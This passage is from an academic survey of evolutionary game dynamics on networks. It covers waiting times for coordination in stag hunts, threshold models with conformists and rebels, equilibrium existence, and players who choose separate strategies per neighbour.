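Some games have no significant barrier. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is always the better reply, so a player who gets the turn defects with probability at least one half, whatever K is. Auletta and colleagues show that if every player has such a dominant strategy, the mixing time is at most on the order of kⁿ × n log n for all noise levels, even if the game has no potential. The factor kⁿ is enormous, but they construct games in which the mixing time grows almost this fast.

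### Rings and complete networks

The barrier depends strongly on the network. On a ring of stag hunters who all play C, the move to D starts when one player switches by mistake, which lowers the potential by 1.0. Each C player next to the D player then has one neighbour on each strategy and prefers D by 0.1. At K = 0.1 such a player chooses D 73% of the time, so a stretch of D players tends to grow, and on a long ring D takes over after about 48% of these first errors. With 30 players, the first error that leads to a takeover comes after about 46,000 turns, or roughly 1,500 per player. With more players it comes after fewer turns per player, because more players can make the error.

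If everyone is linked to everyone else, a small group cannot sustain D. Nearly half of the players must first move to D, each against their own interest. For a fair comparison with the ring, players now average their payoffs and K = 0.05, which leaves the results for the ring exactly as above. On a complete network of 30 players, the expected wait for all-D is then more than 10²³ turns. The barrier is about 0.11 per player, so the wait grows exponentially with the population, whereas the barrier on a ring stays the same.

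Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, was the first to study how the network affects the waiting time. His players are short-sighted, occasionally experiment, and all revise at once. They either meet everyone else with equal probability or sit on a circle and meet only those within a fixed distance. Both populations eventually reach the risk-dominant equilibrium, but with uniform matching the time grows exponentially with the number of players. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, note that on a ring the time stays below a bound that does not depend on the number of players. Ellison concludes that historical factors largely determine play in large populations with uniform matching, while evolutionary forces may determine it in small neighbourhoods.

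Auletta and colleagues quantify the same contrast in coordination games without a risk-dominant strategy, where a player loses δ per link by leaving either equilibrium. On a ring, the mixing time is at least on the order of exp(2δ/K) and at most on the order of exp(2δ/K) × n log n, for every noise level K. The 2δ in the exponent is the payoff a player loses by making an error against two neighbours. On a complete network with summed payoffs, the exponent grows with the square of the number of players.

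For networks in between, they use the cutwidth. Arrange the players in a line, count the links that pass over each gap between neighbouring places, and take the largest count. The cutwidth is the smallest value that any arrangement can achieve. It is 2 for a ring and about n²/4 for a complete network. To get from one profile to another, the players can change strategies in the order of the line. At every stage, only the links that cross the gap between those who have changed and those who haven't can cost more than they did at the start or will at the end. For the stag hunt each such link costs at most 1.1, and the mixing time is at most

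2n³ × exp(1.1 × cutwidth/K) × (0.6n/K + 1).

On a ring this gives an exponent of 2.2/K, although 1.0/K is enough to start the spread of D. The first exponent is larger because the cutwidth does not account for the advantage that D has on every link it already occupies.

### Local and long-range links

This omission can be large. On a d-dimensional lattice with no risk-dominant strategy, the mixing time is exponential in n^((d−1)/d), or √n on a square lattice. Montanari and Saberi point out that adapting the cutwidth argument to a game with a risk-dominant strategy gives the same exponential bound, even though the time should then grow only polynomially.

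Their model has players who revise at random moments, once per unit of time on average, and who use logit choice with summed payoffs. They measure the time until everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy, starting from the worst possible profile, and find its exponent as K approaches zero. The useful quantity is how many links lead out of a group of players compared with the group's size. If a group S of stag hunters switches from C to D on a network of degree d, the potential changes by

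0.05d × (size of S) − 0.55 × (number of links leaving S).

On a square lattice, an L × L block has L² members and 4L links to the outside, so the change in potential is 0.2L² − 2.2L. As the block grows, the potential first falls and then rises. Adding a row of L players to a block changes the potential by 0.2L − 1.1, so the players gain from extending a side of six or more and lose from extending a shorter one. The path to all-D with the smallest drop in potential is to build a block of five by six and then add one player to a side of length six. At that point the potential is 7.0 below its value at all-C, and the block can then grow with hardly any help from errors. This barrier is the same on a lattice of a thousand players as on one of a hundred thousand.

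A random network in which every player has three or more neighbours has no such blocks. Every group of up to half the population has a number of outside links at least proportional to its size, so the potential can keep falling until a fixed share of the players has switched. Montanari and Saberi show how the exponent of the waiting time grows with the number of players n:

| Network | Exponent as n grows |
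|---|---|
| Links only between players close together in a space of fixed dimension | Stays bounded, for any advantage of the risk-dominant strategy |
| d-dimensional lattice plus random long links, with probability falling as distance⁻ʳ and r at least d | At least of order log n / log log n |
| The same lattice with r below d, so that more of the links are long | At least proportional to n, if the advantage is small |
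| Random network with at least three neighbours for each player | At least proportional to n, if the advantage is small |
| Network that grows by linking newcomers to well-connected players, at least two links each | At least proportional to n, if the advantage is small |

The exponent also has to be multiplied by 1/K, and the results hold as K approaches zero for a given network, so the rest of the expression may contain unstated factors that depend on n. The pattern is the same in simulations at moderate noise. On a ring of 1,000 players with three extra links each, the waiting time rises sharply as r falls towards 1 and below.

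Disease shows the opposite pattern, spreading fastest on networks with many long links and hubs. One contact is enough to infect a person, whereas a player in a coordination game switches only when enough of its neighbours have, and long links make a few early adopters unlikely to share neighbours. Montanari and Saberi prove that the same difference between networks holds for a broad class of noisy best-response rules that need not satisfy detailed balance. On lattices the exponent stays bounded whether players revise in turn or all at once. On regular networks where every small group has enough outside neighbours, the waiting time remains exponential in n.

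### When the network does not matter

Kreindler and Young show that a new strategy can spread quickly on any network if it is good enough and the players make enough errors. In their model everyone starts on the old strategy. Two neighbours earn 1 each if both use the old strategy, 1 + α each if both use the new one, and nothing if they differ. One random player revises at a time by logit choice, using payoffs averaged over its neighbours, so its choice depends on the share of them who have adopted. The noise is measured by ε, the probability that a player adopts the new strategy when no neighbour has. Time is the number of revisions per player until half the population has adopted, with each player weighted by its number of neighbours.

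If ε is at least 5% and α is above 0.83, the expected time has an upper limit that does not depend on the size or shape of the network, as long as everyone has at least one neighbour. For ε = 5% and α = 2, for example, the limit is 55 revisions per player. Suppose a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one. If people review their choice once a week and initially choose the best response nine times out of ten, at least half will adopt it within seven months on average.

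The proof doesn't use a potential, so it isn't affected by the failure of Blume's formula on irregular networks. Let f(x), an S-shaped curve, be the probability that a player adopts when a share x of its neighbours has. When players are weighted by their number of links, the average share of adopting neighbours equals the share of adopters in the whole population, since each adopter is counted once on each of its links. Depending on where the adopters are, the average of f can be smaller than f of the average, but it is never smaller than the value at that average of the highest convex curve below f. If that curve is above x for every x up to one half, the expected number of adopters rises from every profile with a minority of them, wherever they are. The expected time is then at most 1/μ, where μ is the value of the convex curve at x = ½ minus one half.

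In the stag hunt, D can serve as the new strategy, with α = (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2. This is too small for the 5% result, which would require a player who hunts stag alone to lose more than 0.915 instead of 0.6. But a higher error rate can make up for a small advantage. With α = 0.2, the condition holds once ε is above about 13%, and at 20% the limit is about 82 revisions per player on any network. At that error rate, however, a player whose neighbours have all adopted D still chooses C 16% of the time, so the population never comes close to uniform.

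The exponential waits on random networks don't contradict this, because they concern small advantages and errors that become ever rarer. As ε falls, the advantage needed for an upper bound on the waiting time that holds on every network keeps rising. On networks where nobody has more than D neighbours, it never needs to exceed D − 2, because with a larger advantage a single adopting neighbour makes adoption the best response. Even then, the proof's bound is never below 2/ε, which is 40 revisions per player when ε is 5%.

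*The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2020) gives a limit of this kind for several competing innovations, and for networks with one-way links, where a coordination game often has no potential of any kind.

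## Two-strategy players with thresholds, alike and mixed

Under best response, the stag hunt's payoff table reduced to a single threshold, 6/11. Any two-strategy game reduces the same way, so we can work out what happens even when every player has a different payoff table.

### From four payoffs to one threshold

Suppose a player earns a when it plays C against C, b when it plays C against D, c when it plays D against C, and d when it plays D against D. It has N neighbours, and x of them play C. Its gain from playing C instead of D is

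(a − c)x − (d − b)(N − x) = δx − (d − b)N, where δ = a − c + d − b.

The player does better with C when the share x/N is above τ = (d − b)/δ if δ is positive, or below τ if δ is negative. If τ is not between 0 and 1, one strategy is better whatever the neighbours do.

| Game | a, b, c, d | δ | τ | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 1, −0.6, 0.5, 0 | 1.1 | 6/11 | C if more than 55% of neighbours play C |
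| Snowdrift game | 2, 1, 3, 0 | −2 | 1/2 | C if fewer than half of neighbours play C |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 5, 1 | −1 | −1 | Always D |

*Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) uses these two numbers to sort players into types. Players with a threshold between 0 and 1 are coordinating if δ is positive and anti-coordinating if δ is negative. All others are stubborn, because one of their two strategies is always at least as good as the other.

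The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same threshold rule in 1978 to explain riots, strikes and the spread of innovations. Most later work on his model assumed that people who join never leave. *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* (Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar, 2012) derived the rule from best response in a coordination game, where players can switch back and forth.

The number of neighbours playing C is a whole number, so many different thresholds lead to the same behaviour. A coordinating player with three neighbours needs two of them to play C whether its threshold is 0.4 or 0.6.

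### Why players of one kind settle

Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, proved that best response reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 if the players are all coordinating or all anti-coordinating. The result holds for every undirected network and every distribution of thresholds, with asynchronous or partially synchronous updating. Coordination describes the spread of norms and innovations, and anti-coordination describes cases such as traffic congestion, where a road becomes less attractive as more people choose it.

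A weighted potential explains the asynchronous case. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number does not change its best response, so we can divide each player's payoffs by the size of its δ. A coordinating player's gain from playing C then becomes x − τN, the number of its neighbours on C minus a constant. The potential is

(number of links between two C players) − (sum of τN over all players on C).

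When a player switches to C, the first term rises by x and the second by τN, so the potential changes by exactly the rescaled gain. For anti-coordinating players, the negative of the same expression is a potential. The two hunters who valued the stag at 1 and 2 had δs of 1.1 and 2.1. Dividing by these gives the weights of 21 and 11 found earlier, up to a common factor.

If all players in a network of m links are of one kind, the potential also limits them to fewer than 4m switches, whatever their payoffs. The proof replaces each player's τN by the number halfway between the largest x at which it prefers one strategy and the smallest x at which it prefers the other. This leaves every choice unchanged, and each profitable switch now raises the potential by at least 1/2. (A player who is indifferent at some x keeps its original τN, and its profitable switches raise the potential by at least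 1.) If we divide each player's constant equally among its links, every link contributes between −1 and 1, so the potential has a range of less than 2m. Ten thousand players on a square lattice therefore stop after fewer than 80,000 switches. The exponentially long sequences in local max-cut are impossible here because each player weighs all its links equally.

Players may settle at many equilibria. Adam and colleagues show that, depending on the thresholds, the number of equilibria on a ring of n players can range from 2 to at least 2^(n/3), which is 1,024 for 30 players. Counting the equilibria is #P-complete even when all players are coordinating. In simulations from random starting profiles, *Behavioral alignment in social networks* found that coordinating players tend to all adopt the strategy they would choose if their neighbours were evenly split. For the stag hunters this is D, because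 they choose C only when more than half of their neighbours do.

### Coordinating players without a potential

The second reason coordinating players settle does not require a potential. When one of them switches to C, C always becomes more attractive to its neighbours, which is why stag hunters could always find an equilibrium even on a one-way ring. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) uses this kind of monotonicity to prove that coordinating best-responders settle with probability 1 under any random order of revision. Anti-coordinating players lack this monotonicity.

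Monotonicity also makes the effect of rewards predictable. Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, call a network game A-coordinating if any player who would update to strategy A would still do so if more of the others were playing A. They prove that if such a game is at an equilibrium and some players start to receive a reward for playing A, nobody switches away from A. The players reach the same new equilibrium whatever order they revise in, after at most n switches.

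In the proof, the first switch must be to A because the reward can only make A more attractive. That switch makes A more attractive still, so every later switch is also to A. The first player to switch under one order of revision will also switch at its next turn under any other, because at least as many players are on A by then. The same argument applies to the second player to switch, the third, and so on.

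Suppose the stag hunt is played on the two triangles joined by a link, with one triangle on C and the other on D, and everyone receives a reward r per link for playing C. The D player at the end of the joining link has one C neighbour out of three, so switching to C changes its payoff by 1.1 − 1.8 + 3r, which is positive if r is above about 0.23. Once it has switched, the other two D players need a reward of only 0.05. So no one switches unless the reward exceeds about 0.23, and then the whole network moves to C. The players stay on C if the reward later stops.

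A larger reward never leads to fewer players on A, so when all players get the same reward, Riehl and colleagues use binary search to find the smallest one that moves everyone to A. When rewards can differ, they pick players one at a time, favouring those who would bring the most others to A for the least money.

The guarantee that the order of revisions makes no difference depends on starting at an equilibrium. The four-player network described at the beginning did not start at one, and it ended on C or D depending on who revised first.

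Players can settle without all choosing the same strategy. *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* (2021) shows that coordinating players on weighted networks, including those with one-way links, are certain to end up on a single strategy if and only if the game has no equilibrium in which both strategies coexist. The two triangles have such an equilibrium, so their players can remain divided.

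### When all players revise at once

Adam and colleagues prove that if all players are coordinating and revise simultaneously, they end in a cycle of length at most two, in which each player either keeps one strategy or switches at every step. They reach this cycle within a constant times n² steps, and within n steps if the network is a tree or a ring with an even number of players.

Their proof turns simultaneous revision into revision in turn. Give every player a left copy and a right copy, and link the left copy of one player to the right copy of another if the two players are neighbours. Let the left copies hold the previous profile and the right copies the current one. If the left copies now respond to the right copies, they hold the next profile. No two left copies are linked, so it makes no difference whether they revise together or one by one. The copies are therefore playing an ordinary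 asynchronous game, with a potential, on a network with twice as many links. When a round of revisions changes nothing, the next profile equals the previous one, and the players either stand still or alternate between two profiles. (The argument assumes that a player who is indifferent always chooses the same strategy.)

The construction works for any symmetric link weights, including negative ones, so it also covers networks of anti-coordinating players. These networks can have a cycle of length two, in which everyone starts on C, switches to D and then switches back. *Using Synchronous Boolean Networks to Model Several Phenomena of Collective Behavior* shows that this happens on any network in which all players are anti-conformists with non-zero thresholds and everyone has a neighbour. Conformists who all start on C stay on C.

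### Conformists and rebels

Cao and colleagues use "conformist" for a coordinating player with a threshold of one half, and "rebel" for an anti-coordinating player with the same threshold. If one conformist and one rebel are linked only to each other, they play matching pennies and never settle. If they revise at the same time, they cycle through all four strategy profiles, so the two-step limit on cycle length also fails when the two types are mixed.

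A coordinating player and an anti-coordinating player have δs of opposite signs, so, as in matching pennies, rescaling by positive weights cannot give their link a weighted potential. One such link is enough to rule out a weighted potential for the whole network.

An equilibrium can still exist when a conformist is linked to a rebel, because the players' other neighbours may offset that link. If two conformists and a rebel are all linked to one another, the conformists can choose the same strategy and the rebel the opposite one. Each conformist then has one neighbour on each strategy and no reason to switch.

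Conformists, rebels and stubborn players are enough to represent any mixture of two-strategy players with different payoffs. Cao and colleagues prove this by adding stubborn neighbours until every threshold becomes one half. For example, a stag hunter with four neighbours plays C if at least three of them do. With a fifth neighbour who always plays D, it plays C exactly when a majority of its neighbours do. The new game has the same equilibria, and the original players make the same moves if they start in the same profile and revise in the same order.

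No fast method is likely to tell whether a given mixed network has an equilibrium, because the problem is NP-hard. Cao and colleagues therefore look for sufficient conditions, and prove that a game with conformists, rebels and stubborn players has an equilibrium if any one of these holds:

- No conformist is linked to a rebel.
- For one of the two strategies, every conformist has at least half of its neighbours among the conformists and the stubborn players on that strategy.
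- The rebels can be split into two groups, one for C and one for D, so that every rebel has at least half of its neighbours among the rebels of the other group and the stubborn players on the opposite strategy.

Under the first condition, the network separates into parts that each have a potential, so asynchronous best response also reaches an equilibrium. Under the second, all conformists can adopt the strategy in question, and none will leave it whatever the rebels do. The rebels then face neighbours whose strategies are fixed, and the game among the rebels has a potential. The third condition works the same way with the roles reversed. For example, if an even number of rebels form a ring and each also has two conformist neighbours, the rebels can alternate between C and D around the ring, whatever the conformists do.

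With general thresholds, the player's own threshold replaces "half". Stag hunters can all stay on C if at least 6/11 of each one's neighbours are also hunters, and on D if at least 5/11 are. On a square lattice with four neighbours each, this means at least three hunters among each one's neighbours for C and two for D.

### Where the coordinating players sit

The second condition and the one for stag hunters follow a result in *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games*, which Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021) proved for weighted networks without stubborn players. They call the set of coordinating players cohesive if each member has at least a share r of its links, by weight, inside the set, where r is the threshold. If the set is cohesive, the game has an equilibrium in which all coordinating players choose C. If each member has at least a share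 1 − r of its links inside the set, the game has an equilibrium in which they all choose D.

Cohesion is not necessary for an equilibrium to exist. In one example, one anti-coordinating player and five coordinating players have an equilibrium in which all five agree. If one link is removed, the five no longer form a cohesive set, but the game still has an equilibrium, in which one of them sides with the anti-coordinating player. If a second link is also removed, the game has no equilibrium.

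Cohesion does not guarantee that the players reach an equilibrium either. Suppose there are two groups of four conformists, and the members of each group are all linked to one another. A ninth conformist has one neighbour in each group and a third neighbour who is a rebel with no other links. All nine conformists have more than half of their neighbours among the conformists, so the game has equilibria in which the conformists all play the same strategy and the rebel plays the other. But if one group starts on C and the other on D, nobody in either group will ever switch. The ninth conformist then has one neighbour in the groups playing each strategy, so it copies the rebel, while the rebel switches away from it, and the two never settle.

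Arditti and colleagues exclude such cases with a second condition, indecomposability. It requires that whenever the coordinating players are split between C and D, at least one of them wants to switch, even if all its anti-coordinating neighbours play the same action as it does. If the coordinating players are both cohesive and indecomposable, then from every profile some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium in which all the coordinating players play the same action. Players who revise in random order will eventually follow such a sequence.

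In the proof, only one kind of player moves at a time. While the anti-coordinating players are held fixed, the coordinating players' game has a potential, so they can reach an equilibrium by moves that increase it. Indecomposability ensures that they all play the same strategy at this equilibrium. The coordinating players are then held fixed while the anti-coordinating players reach an equilibrium in the same way, using their own potential. If the coordinating players can no longer sustain their strategy, they all switch to the other one, which cohesion ensures they can sustain, and the anti-coordinating players adjust once more.

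The same nine conformists and one rebel pass both tests if all ten are linked to one another. However the conformists split between the two strategies, the smaller group has at most four members. Each of them matches at most four of its nine neighbours, three in its own group and possibly the rebel, so it switches. Whether these ten players are certain to settle therefore depends on the network that links them.

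Indecomposability is also not necessary for the players to reach an equilibrium. The triangle of two conformists and a rebel does not meet the condition, because when the conformists disagree, the rebel's support is enough to leave either of them indifferent. But the rebel can support only one of them at a time, so the other has both neighbours against it and switches. The rebel then opposes them both.

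### Large random networks

Cao and colleagues place conformists, rebels and both kinds of stubborn player at random on sparse random networks, where the average number of neighbours stays fixed as the population grows. They prove that the probability that an equilibrium exists goes to zero as the number of players goes to infinity.

Four players are enough to rule out a pure equilibrium. This happens when a rebel's only neighbours are a stubborn C player, a stubborn D player and a conformist with no other links. The stubborn players' effects on the rebel cancel out, so the rebel and the conformist play matching pennies whatever happens elsewhere. A large enough random network will almost certainly contain such a group.

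However, the network may have to be very large. With four neighbours on average and each type making up a quarter of the players, a group of exactly this kind occurs about once in every 12,000 players. In simulations with averages of 4, 8 and 16 neighbours, Cao and colleagues found that equilibria had practically disappeared at 800 players, so other arrangements must account for most of the disappearance. Their test detects an equilibrium only if best response reaches one from at least one of three random starting profiles within 1,000 steps per player, so it can miss some.

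One local conflict does not mean that the whole population is in turmoil. In the four-player group, only two players keep switching. To predict the behaviour of the population as a whole, Cao and colleagues use two differential equations, one for the share of conformists on C and one for the share of rebels. They assume that each player's neighbours are a typical sample for its type. The outcome then depends on how often players of different types are linked. If the number of conformist–rebel links is below

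2 × √(conformist–conformist links × rebel–rebel links),

the equations have a stable state in which all conformists agree. Lasting oscillations of the shares require more conformist–rebel links than this. With 1,000 links among conformists and 250 among rebels, for example, the boundary is at 1,000 links between the two kinds.

The method is approximate, and its errors grow as the thresholds spread out around one half. Cao and colleagues also tried it on friendship networks from 13 schools, using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players care about their neighbours' payoffs and about matching their friends. They set each student's altruism from survey answers. In the three networks that contained both conformists and rebels, replacing the original players with conformists, rebels and stubborn players changed the cooperation rate by less than 5 percentage points. Replacing this simplified game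 with the equations changed the rate by less than 1 percentage point.

### Players who see only some of their neighbours

So far every player has known what all its neighbours are doing. Cao and colleagues also study players who, each time they revise, see each neighbour only with some probability strictly between 0 and 1. A player then chooses its best response to the neighbours it sees, and keeps its strategy if it sees none.

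For a profile to last, no player may want to switch whichever neighbours it sees. A coordinating player who sees a single neighbour copies it, so it must already match all its neighbours. An anti-coordinating player must differ from all of its own. Cao and colleagues prove that such a profile exists if and only if three conditions hold:

- No coordinating player is linked to an anti-coordinating one.
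- In each connected group of coordinating players, all the stubborn neighbours of the group play the same strategy.
- Each connected group of anti-coordinating players can be divided into two sides with no links within a side, where all stubborn neighbours of one side play C and all those of the other play D.

Best response converges to a lasting profile if one exists. Otherwise, the players keep switching, and the probabilities of the profiles converge to a long-run distribution. Cao and colleagues state that the lasting profile or the distribution is unique, but this requires enough stubborn players. A connected group of stag hunters with no stubborn neighbour can end on either C or D. If every connected group of stag hunters has at least one stubborn neighbour, the lasting profile is unique, because the stubborn players' strategies determine everyone else's.

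Limited information can remove equilibria that exist under full information. If everyone sees all their neighbours, the two triangles keep their different strategies. If each neighbour is visible only half the time, a player at the end of the joining link sees only its neighbour in the other triangle in one revision out of eight, and then it switches. Eventually all six players agree. Limited information can also stop a player from settling. A stag hunter whose two neighbours are a stubborn C player and a stubborn D player would settle on D with full information. If it sees each neighbour only half the time, it moves to C when it sees only the C player and to D whenever it sees the D player, so it keeps switching and plays C a third of the time.

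The same results hold when all players revise at once, because there is always some chance that a player sees nobody and keeps their current strategy. Under full information, two linked stag hunters can swap C and D forever. Under partial information, they stop swapping once only one of them sees the other in a given round. If each sees the other half the time, this takes two rounds on average.

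## Letting players choose a separate strategy for each neighbour

In every model so far, a player uses one strategy against all its neighbours. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) includes this rule in its definition of a polymatrix game, a network game in which a player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs on each link.

Requiring each player to use the same strategy against every neighbour forces players to compromise. With only two strategies, if three players form a triangle and each wants to differ from both others, at most two of the three links can join different strategies. The rule also makes some games hard to solve. Finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in the network coordination games described earlier, where both players on a link receive the same payoff and, as *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) states, each player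 must choose the same action on all its links. If players could choose separately for each link, the problem would be trivial, because the two players on a link could choose the strategies with the largest payoff in their table and neither would gain by switching.

### A larger strategy set that is easier to analyse

Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Strategic Differentiation in Non-Cooperative Games on Networks*, call players differentiators if they can use different strategies against different opponents. A differentiator's strategy is a vector that assigns a strategy from the player's ordinary set to each neighbour, or to each group if the game takes place in groups. A player in a stag hunt with three neighbours therefore has eight possible vectors instead of two strategies. *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity* (2018) calls the same idea "interactive diversity".

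With k strategies and d neighbours there are kᵈ lists. If everyone differentiates, each of the m links has a strategy at both ends, so the network has k²ᵐ profiles. The table gives the numbers for two strategies:

| Network | Links | Profiles with one strategy per player | Profiles if all differentiate | Profiles to check link by link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path of three | 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Triangle with a fourth player attached | 4 | 16 | 256 | 16 |
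| Ring of 30 | 30 | about 10⁹ | about 10¹⁸ | 120 |
| 30 players, all linked | 435 | about 10⁹ | about 10²⁶² | 1,740 |

The numbers in the last column are small because a player's best response on one link no longer depends on its other links. On the path, player 2's payoff is the sum of what it earns against player 1, which depends only on its entry for player 1, and what it earns against player 3, which depends only on its entry for player 3. Player 2 can therefore maximise each amount separately. The same is true of every player, so a profile is an equilibrium exactly when the two strategies on each link form an equilibrium of that link's two-player game. As Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016) put it in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, "the network disappears".

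In the stag hunt, each link then has two equilibria, CC and DD, so the ring of 30 has 2³⁰ equilibria, compared with two when each player has a single strategy. If players revise in turn, the first to revise on a link matches the other, and after that neither wants to change, so each link needs at most one switch.

Differentiation also changes the long-run distribution under logit choice. The potential is still the sum of the pair potentials, but each term now involves two entries that appear in no other term, so the links are statistically independent. Because D is risk-dominant, each link is on DD about 73% of the time and on CC about 27% at K = 0.1. On the ring of 30 players, all-D has a probability of 99.97% at this noise level when each player uses a single strategy. When everyone differentiates, the probability that all 30 links are on DD falls to about 0.007%, because the links no longer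 reinforce one another.

This decoupling requires that payoffs add up over the links and that players judge each entry by what it earns on its own link. The first condition fails in *Edge Games* (2025), which concerns drones choosing partners to cooperate with. One drone has 11 neighbours and therefore 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible sets of partners. The paper greatly reduces the strategy sets by treating each link as a decision-maker with two strategies. But these links play a public goods game with the links next to them, so their choices still depend on one another.

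### Counting one player as several

Szabó and Borsos remark that we can count a player who uses two strategies against its co-players as two players. We can therefore turn a game with differentiators into an ordinary network game by replacing each differentiator who has d neighbours with d copies, each linked to a different one of those neighbours. The copies can safely revise their strategies at the same time because no two of them are linked. Players who do not differentiate remain single players.

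On the path of three, splitting player 2 leaves two separate pairs. In general, splitting players doesn't change the number of links, so the earlier limit of 6m switches in the stag hunt still holds if we count each change of an entry as one switch.

Splitting a player also breaks every cycle that passes through it. Some games lacked a weighted potential because the products of the link weights around a cycle differed between the two directions, as in the triangle of hunters who each valued a stag at 2 with the next player clockwise and at 1 with the other. If one of these hunters differentiates, the triangle becomes a path of four nodes, which always has a weighted potential. The same change gives a weighted potential to the triangle of players who want to differ and who give their neighbours weights of 1.01 and 1. Only cycles made up entirely of players with a single strategy still need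 equal products in both directions.

Differentiation can also remove an equilibrium. Two conformists and a rebel, all linked to one another, have an equilibrium when each uses the same strategy with both neighbours. If all three differentiate, each link between a conformist and the rebel becomes a separate game of matching pennies, and its two players never settle.

### When only some players differentiate

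The network still matters if some players use one strategy for all their neighbours. In the two triangles of stag hunters joined by a link, suppose one triangle plays C, the other plays D, and only the D player on the joining link differentiates. It plays C against its neighbour in the other triangle and D against its two partners in its own. Its payoff rises from 0.5 to 1, and the neighbour's payoff on that link rises from −0.6 to 1.

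The differentiator also stops C from spreading. Without it, a reward of about 0.23 per link for playing C was enough to make the player at the end of the link switch to C, and the rest of its triangle followed. A differentiator chooses its strategy for each neighbour separately, so it will play C against a D partner only if the reward is above 0.6. Its partners need the same reward before they switch, so the whole triangle stays on D until the reward exceeds 0.6.

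Govaert and Cao point out that a differentiator that chooses well earns at least as much as it would with a single strategy, as long as the other players' strategies stay the same, because it could choose that single strategy for every neighbour.

### The convergence theorem

Govaert and Cao prove that best response still reaches an equilibrium with any number of differentiators, anywhere in the network, if players revise one at a time, the local games have weighted potentials, and each player has the same weight in all of its local games. The theorem concerns group games in which each player is the centre of a group made up of itself and its neighbours, so a player with d neighbours belongs to d + 1 groups.

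Let ρⱼ be the potential of the game in group j, and let wⱼ be the weight of that group in its members' total payoffs. The assumption is that each player i has a positive number αᵢ such that, when i switches in any of its groups, its payoff from that group's game changes by αᵢ times the change in ρⱼ. (The number multiplies the change in the potential, not the change in the payoff as in the earlier definition, so it is the inverse of the earlier weight.)

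The proof begins by giving every player a list of strategies. A player who does not differentiate has a list whose entries are all the same and must change together. Each group's game then depends on exactly one entry from each member.

Now suppose that player i changes one or more entries. In each group j where it does so, its total payoff changes by wⱼαᵢ times the change in ρⱼ. Because αᵢ is the same in every group, it can be taken outside the sum, and the change in i's payoff is αᵢ times the change in

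P = w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + … + wₙρₙ.

Groups without i contribute nothing to the change, so P is a weighted potential for the whole game. This is enough for best response to reach an equilibrium. Govaert and Cao note that the proof also works for games on links if both players give their link the same weight.

Only players with a single strategy need the same αᵢ in every group. When such a player switches, it may gain in one group and lose in another, so if its αᵢ differed between groups, its total payoff could rise while P fell. A differentiator changes an entry only if it gains in that group, so each of its entries could have its own αᵢ and P would still rise.

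Ordinal potentials don't carry over in the same way, and Govaert and Cao report finding no conditions under which they do. In a variation on the two conformists and the rebel, each conformist earns 2 for matching the other conformist and 1 for matching the rebel, while the rebel earns 2 for differing from the first conformist and 1 for differing from the second. With single strategies, the conformists follow each other and the rebel opposes the first of them, so everyone stops after at most three switches. No player is ever indifferent, and the game has an ordinal potential. If all three differentiate, each link to the rebel is again a game of matching pennies, and the switching never ends.

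If everyone differentiates in a game on links, however, it is enough for each link to have an ordinal potential, because no player has to weigh gains on one link against losses on another. The stag hunt on the path kept an ordinal potential only if the side bets were below 0.025, because the middle player had to weigh its neighbours against each other. If that player differentiates, the bets only need to be below 0.25, as on a single link.

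### Public goods and imitation

Govaert and Cao simulate a linear public goods game on two networks of 50 players. They generated the networks by preferential attachment, in which new players tend to link to well-connected ones. Each player plays in every group it belongs to, and a cooperator divides a total contribution of 1 equally among its groups. Each group's contributions are multiplied by a factor r, which is 1 in the reported runs, and shared equally among its members.

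Half the players start as cooperators, chosen at random. Players update by imitation instead of best response. A player with a single strategy copies its highest-earning neighbour, or keeps its own strategy if no neighbour earns more. In each group, a differentiator copies what the group's highest earner does in that group. The number of differentiators ranges from zero to four, and each result is an average of ten runs.

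When the differentiators were the best-connected players, cooperation tended to increase with their number. With four differentiators, almost half the players cooperated at the end, a level not reached without any. The effects were weaker when the differentiators had few neighbours. The paper also states that differentiators can hinder cooperation in some positions, but gives no figures for this.

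Govaert and Cao explain the increase with what they call false strategy attribution. A well-connected differentiator earns a lot by defecting in groups where others cooperate. A neighbour sees the high total payoff and copies the strategy that the differentiator uses in their shared group. If that strategy is cooperation, the neighbour starts to cooperate, although the differentiator earned most of its payoff by defecting in other groups.

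The theorem does not explain these results, because it concerns best response. Under best response, nobody would contribute in this game, with or without differentiators, because a contributor gets back only its share of what it puts in, which is at most half when r is 1. The cooperation in the simulations therefore comes from imitation, and the evidence for it is limited to two small networks and one value of r. Govaert and Cao also observed that with many differentiators, r matters less and the outcome depends mainly on the starting profile and the network.

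Even if every player chooses a separate strategy for each neighbour, imitation makes the games on different links depend on each other, because players compare total payoffs. *Adoption of simultaneous different strategies against different opponents enhances cooperation* (2009) studied a Prisoner's Dilemma on a square lattice and a ring, and found that some cooperation survives even when the temptation to defect is very large. Wardil and da Silva (2010), in *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations*, let everyone play with everyone else. Each player compares its total payoff with that of a random opponent. If the opponent earns more, the player may copy the strategy that the opponent uses against it and apply that strategy in its own interaction with the lowest payoff.

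Mutual cooperation never breaks down under this rule. A player can copy defection only from a neighbour who defects against it, so it always has an interaction with a lower payoff than mutual cooperation, and it changes its strategy there. When players started by cooperating in half of their interactions, a quarter of all interactions were mutual cooperation. With asynchronous updating, cooperation among 100 players stayed near 25%. With synchronous updating, it spread to all interactions among 40 players, because two players who defect against each other can both switch to cooperation at once. In larger populations, this spread takes extremely long.

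### When players can treat neighbours separately

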